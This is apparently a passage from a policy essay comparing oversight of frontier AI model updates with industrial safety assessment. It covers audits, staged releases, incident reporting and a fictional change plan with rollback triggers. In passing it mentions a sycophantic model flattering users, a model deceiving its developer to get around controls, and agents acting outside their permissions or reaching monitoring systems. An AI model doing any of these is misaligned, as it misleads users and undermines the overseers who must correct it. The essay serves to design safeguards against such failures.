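| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, plus an outside auditor | The same; the auditor checks compliance with the law | The developer does, but the audit is annual |
| EU code of practice | The developer and usually outside evaluators | Systemic risks of the model | Yes |
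| US testing agreements of 2024 | Government testers | Capabilities and safeguards | Yes, by agreement |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An earlier draft included third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left them out. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

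The Illinois audits start in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe significant departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

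These protections are sensible, but auditors would still face some commercial pressure, because there may be only a dozen or so developers large enough to need an audit, and losing one would mean losing a good part of the market. Timing is a bigger weakness, because IEC 61511 requires an assessment before start-up, whereas an annual audit of a model like GPT-4o would review about five updates after users already had them.

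The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to assessment before start-up. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to report on a model's systemic risks to the European Commission's AI Office and to have independent evaluators test the model. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. Such evaluators are scarce, but the second exception allows new kinds of model to go without outside tests, whereas IEC 61508 calls for more independent assessment in those cases.

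American pre-release access began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test major models before and after release. CAISI and its British counterpart were among the groups that attacked versions of the classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues developed. Government testers have no clients to lose and may know classified details about weapons that a private auditor does not. Under those agreements they tested and advised, but the developer still decided whether to release.

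Industrial assessment also depends on standards of good practice that the profession has agreed on. An assessor can look up which techniques IEC 61508 highly recommends at SIL 3, whereas an auditor of a frontier model mostly has to rely on the developer's own framework.

### Releasing in stages and reporting incidents

ENEOS used its policy to advise operators for six months before connecting it to the valves. Developers can do something similar with shadow deployment, where a new system processes real traffic but does not yet control what users see. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final classifier system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which is how they obtained the 0.05% refusal rate. To test a new model this way, developers could generate answers to real requests and have reviewers compare them with the answers users received.

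The next stage is release to a small share of users. By the rule of three, a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 has a 95% chance of showing up in 300,000 conversations. A service with 500 million weekly users could gather that many in a week from a fraction of 1% of them. But somebody must also recognise the fault. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its launch produced plenty of evidence of the fault, but on the company's measures it counted in the model's favour.

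Staged deployment relies on the first stage being the safest and on the developer being able to go back, but neither is guaranteed. Developers usually deploy a new model internally first, where an agent may have access to the company's code, computers and even monitoring systems. They also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so the decision to release an open-weight model is final.

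After a model is released, incident reports are supposed to help companies learn from each other's incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In California, developers send the reports to the state's emergency services office, Cal OES, along with summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

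To count as a critical safety incident, an event must usually involve death, injury or mass harm that the laws call catastrophic. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The GPT-4o episode would not have qualified, nor would a jailbreak that a researcher found but never used. A plant learns mostly from events below this threshold, such as the vessel's high-pressure alarms.

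The public will learn little from the reports. California's annual summary starts in 2027 and will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) points out. New York will publish summaries on similar terms from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. Anonymity can encourage reporting, and aviation has long removed names from voluntary near-miss reports. But pilots' reports still describe the circumstances in enough detail for others to act on. Waymo's recall report on school buses shows how much a named, specific account can explain.

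### A change plan for a fictional update

Suppose a company wants to update Heron, an invented assistant with 20 million weekly users. Version 4.0 had a full outside assessment, and version 4.2 is now in service. The company plans to train version 4.3 on new programming tasks and to add user ratings to its reward. Its plan might fit on one page:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | System prompt, tools, permissions, memory function and external classifier |
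| Possible effects | More flattery, weaker refusals, and a probe that no longer matches the model's internal signals |
| Triggers for a new outside assessment | A capability threshold crossed; a new tool that can spend money or delete data; any test limit missed twice |
| Sign-off | The head of assessment, who does not report to the product team. A tester's written objection stops the release until the head of assessment answers it in writing |
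| Stages | Shadow deployment for a week, 20,000 users for three days, 200,000 users for a week, then everyone |
| Monitoring | At each stage, reviewers read 1,000 random conversations, with the users' consent |
| Rollback | Automatic if more than 5% of those conversations are sycophantic, or if an agent exceeds its permissions. Version 4.2 stays loaded with its own prompt and probe, and must be back in service within an hour |
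| Memory | Notes written by 4.3 carry its version number, so that engineers can remove them after a rollback |
| Record | Data, reward weights, test results, failed attempts and objections, kept for the auditor |

The tests before the first stage compare the new version with 4.0, because comparing it only with 4.2 would allow a slow decline:

| Test | Version 4.0 | Limit for version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
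| Sycophantic answers in 2,000 conversations, half with stored notes | 3% | 4% |
| Dangerous answers to 3,000 weapons requests | None | None |
| Serious weaknesses found in 500 hours of expert attacks | None | None |
| Refusals of 20,000 harmless science requests | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Agent actions outside permissions in 3,000 tasks | None | None |

A version whose true rate of sycophancy was 6% would almost never pass the first test. However, zero failures in 3,000 trials would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000. The plan relies on the expert attacks and the later stages to make up for some of this uncertainty.

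The memory entry covers the model's saved notes, which conventional rollback leaves in place. If version 4.3 flatters a user and saves a note that the user's business plan is brilliant, version 4.2 will read that note after the rollback.

A regulator could approve the triggers and limits in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans, and leave the developer to apply them to each update.

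### Cost, speed and paper compliance

Large developers could probably afford these measures. Expert attacks are probably the largest expense. The final classifier system received about 1,736 hours of them, which would cost roughly $350,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Five updates a year at that price would cost $1.7 million, or 0.35% of revenue for the smallest company that the state laws count as large. Runtime protection has become cheaper. If the earlier design still added 23% to computing costs, the probe-based system would add less than 1%. Cost is a stronger objection for small developers, but the audit rule exempts them.

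A more serious objection is that slow approval can itself cause harm. OpenAI reduced the effects of its faulty update within hours by editing the system prompt, and a rule that required weeks of tests first would have left users with the bad version. Plants handle this by keeping an approved state to return to. Going back to a tested version needs little new evidence, so it can happen immediately. Developers can also make an emergency edit first and have it reviewed within days. Even an edit that only makes the model more cautious needs that review, because a model that suddenly refuses questions about overdoses could put people in danger.

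The stages in the Heron plan take about two and a half weeks for an ordinary update. GPT-4o received a major update roughly every ten weeks, and a developer could keep that pace by preparing the next version while the current one goes through these stages. A developer could release a new version every week only if it showed that each change was small enough to need fewer tests. Competition makes the delay harder for developers to accept, which is an argument for applying the same rule to every large developer.

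The hardest objection to answer is that companies will produce documents instead of improving safety. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because the state does not judge whether a model is good or bad. Auditors determine whether developers follow their own protocols, so a company with a vague protocol can pass easily. Penalties may even encourage vagueness, because a framework that promises little carries the least legal risk. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

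Audits can still do more than check documents. An auditor could pick three of the year's updates at random, ask for the raw results and repeat some of the tests. The Illinois law's access rule may be broad enough to allow this, though nobody has tried it yet.

Plants also test their safeguards directly. Technicians check that a shutdown valve works by making it close, rather than relying on its paperwork. A developer could test its release process the same way by secretly submitting a model deliberately trained to be sycophantic, or one with a weakened safeguard, to see whether the reviewers stop it. The auditor could then report how many of these faulty models the company submitted that year and how many the reviewers missed.
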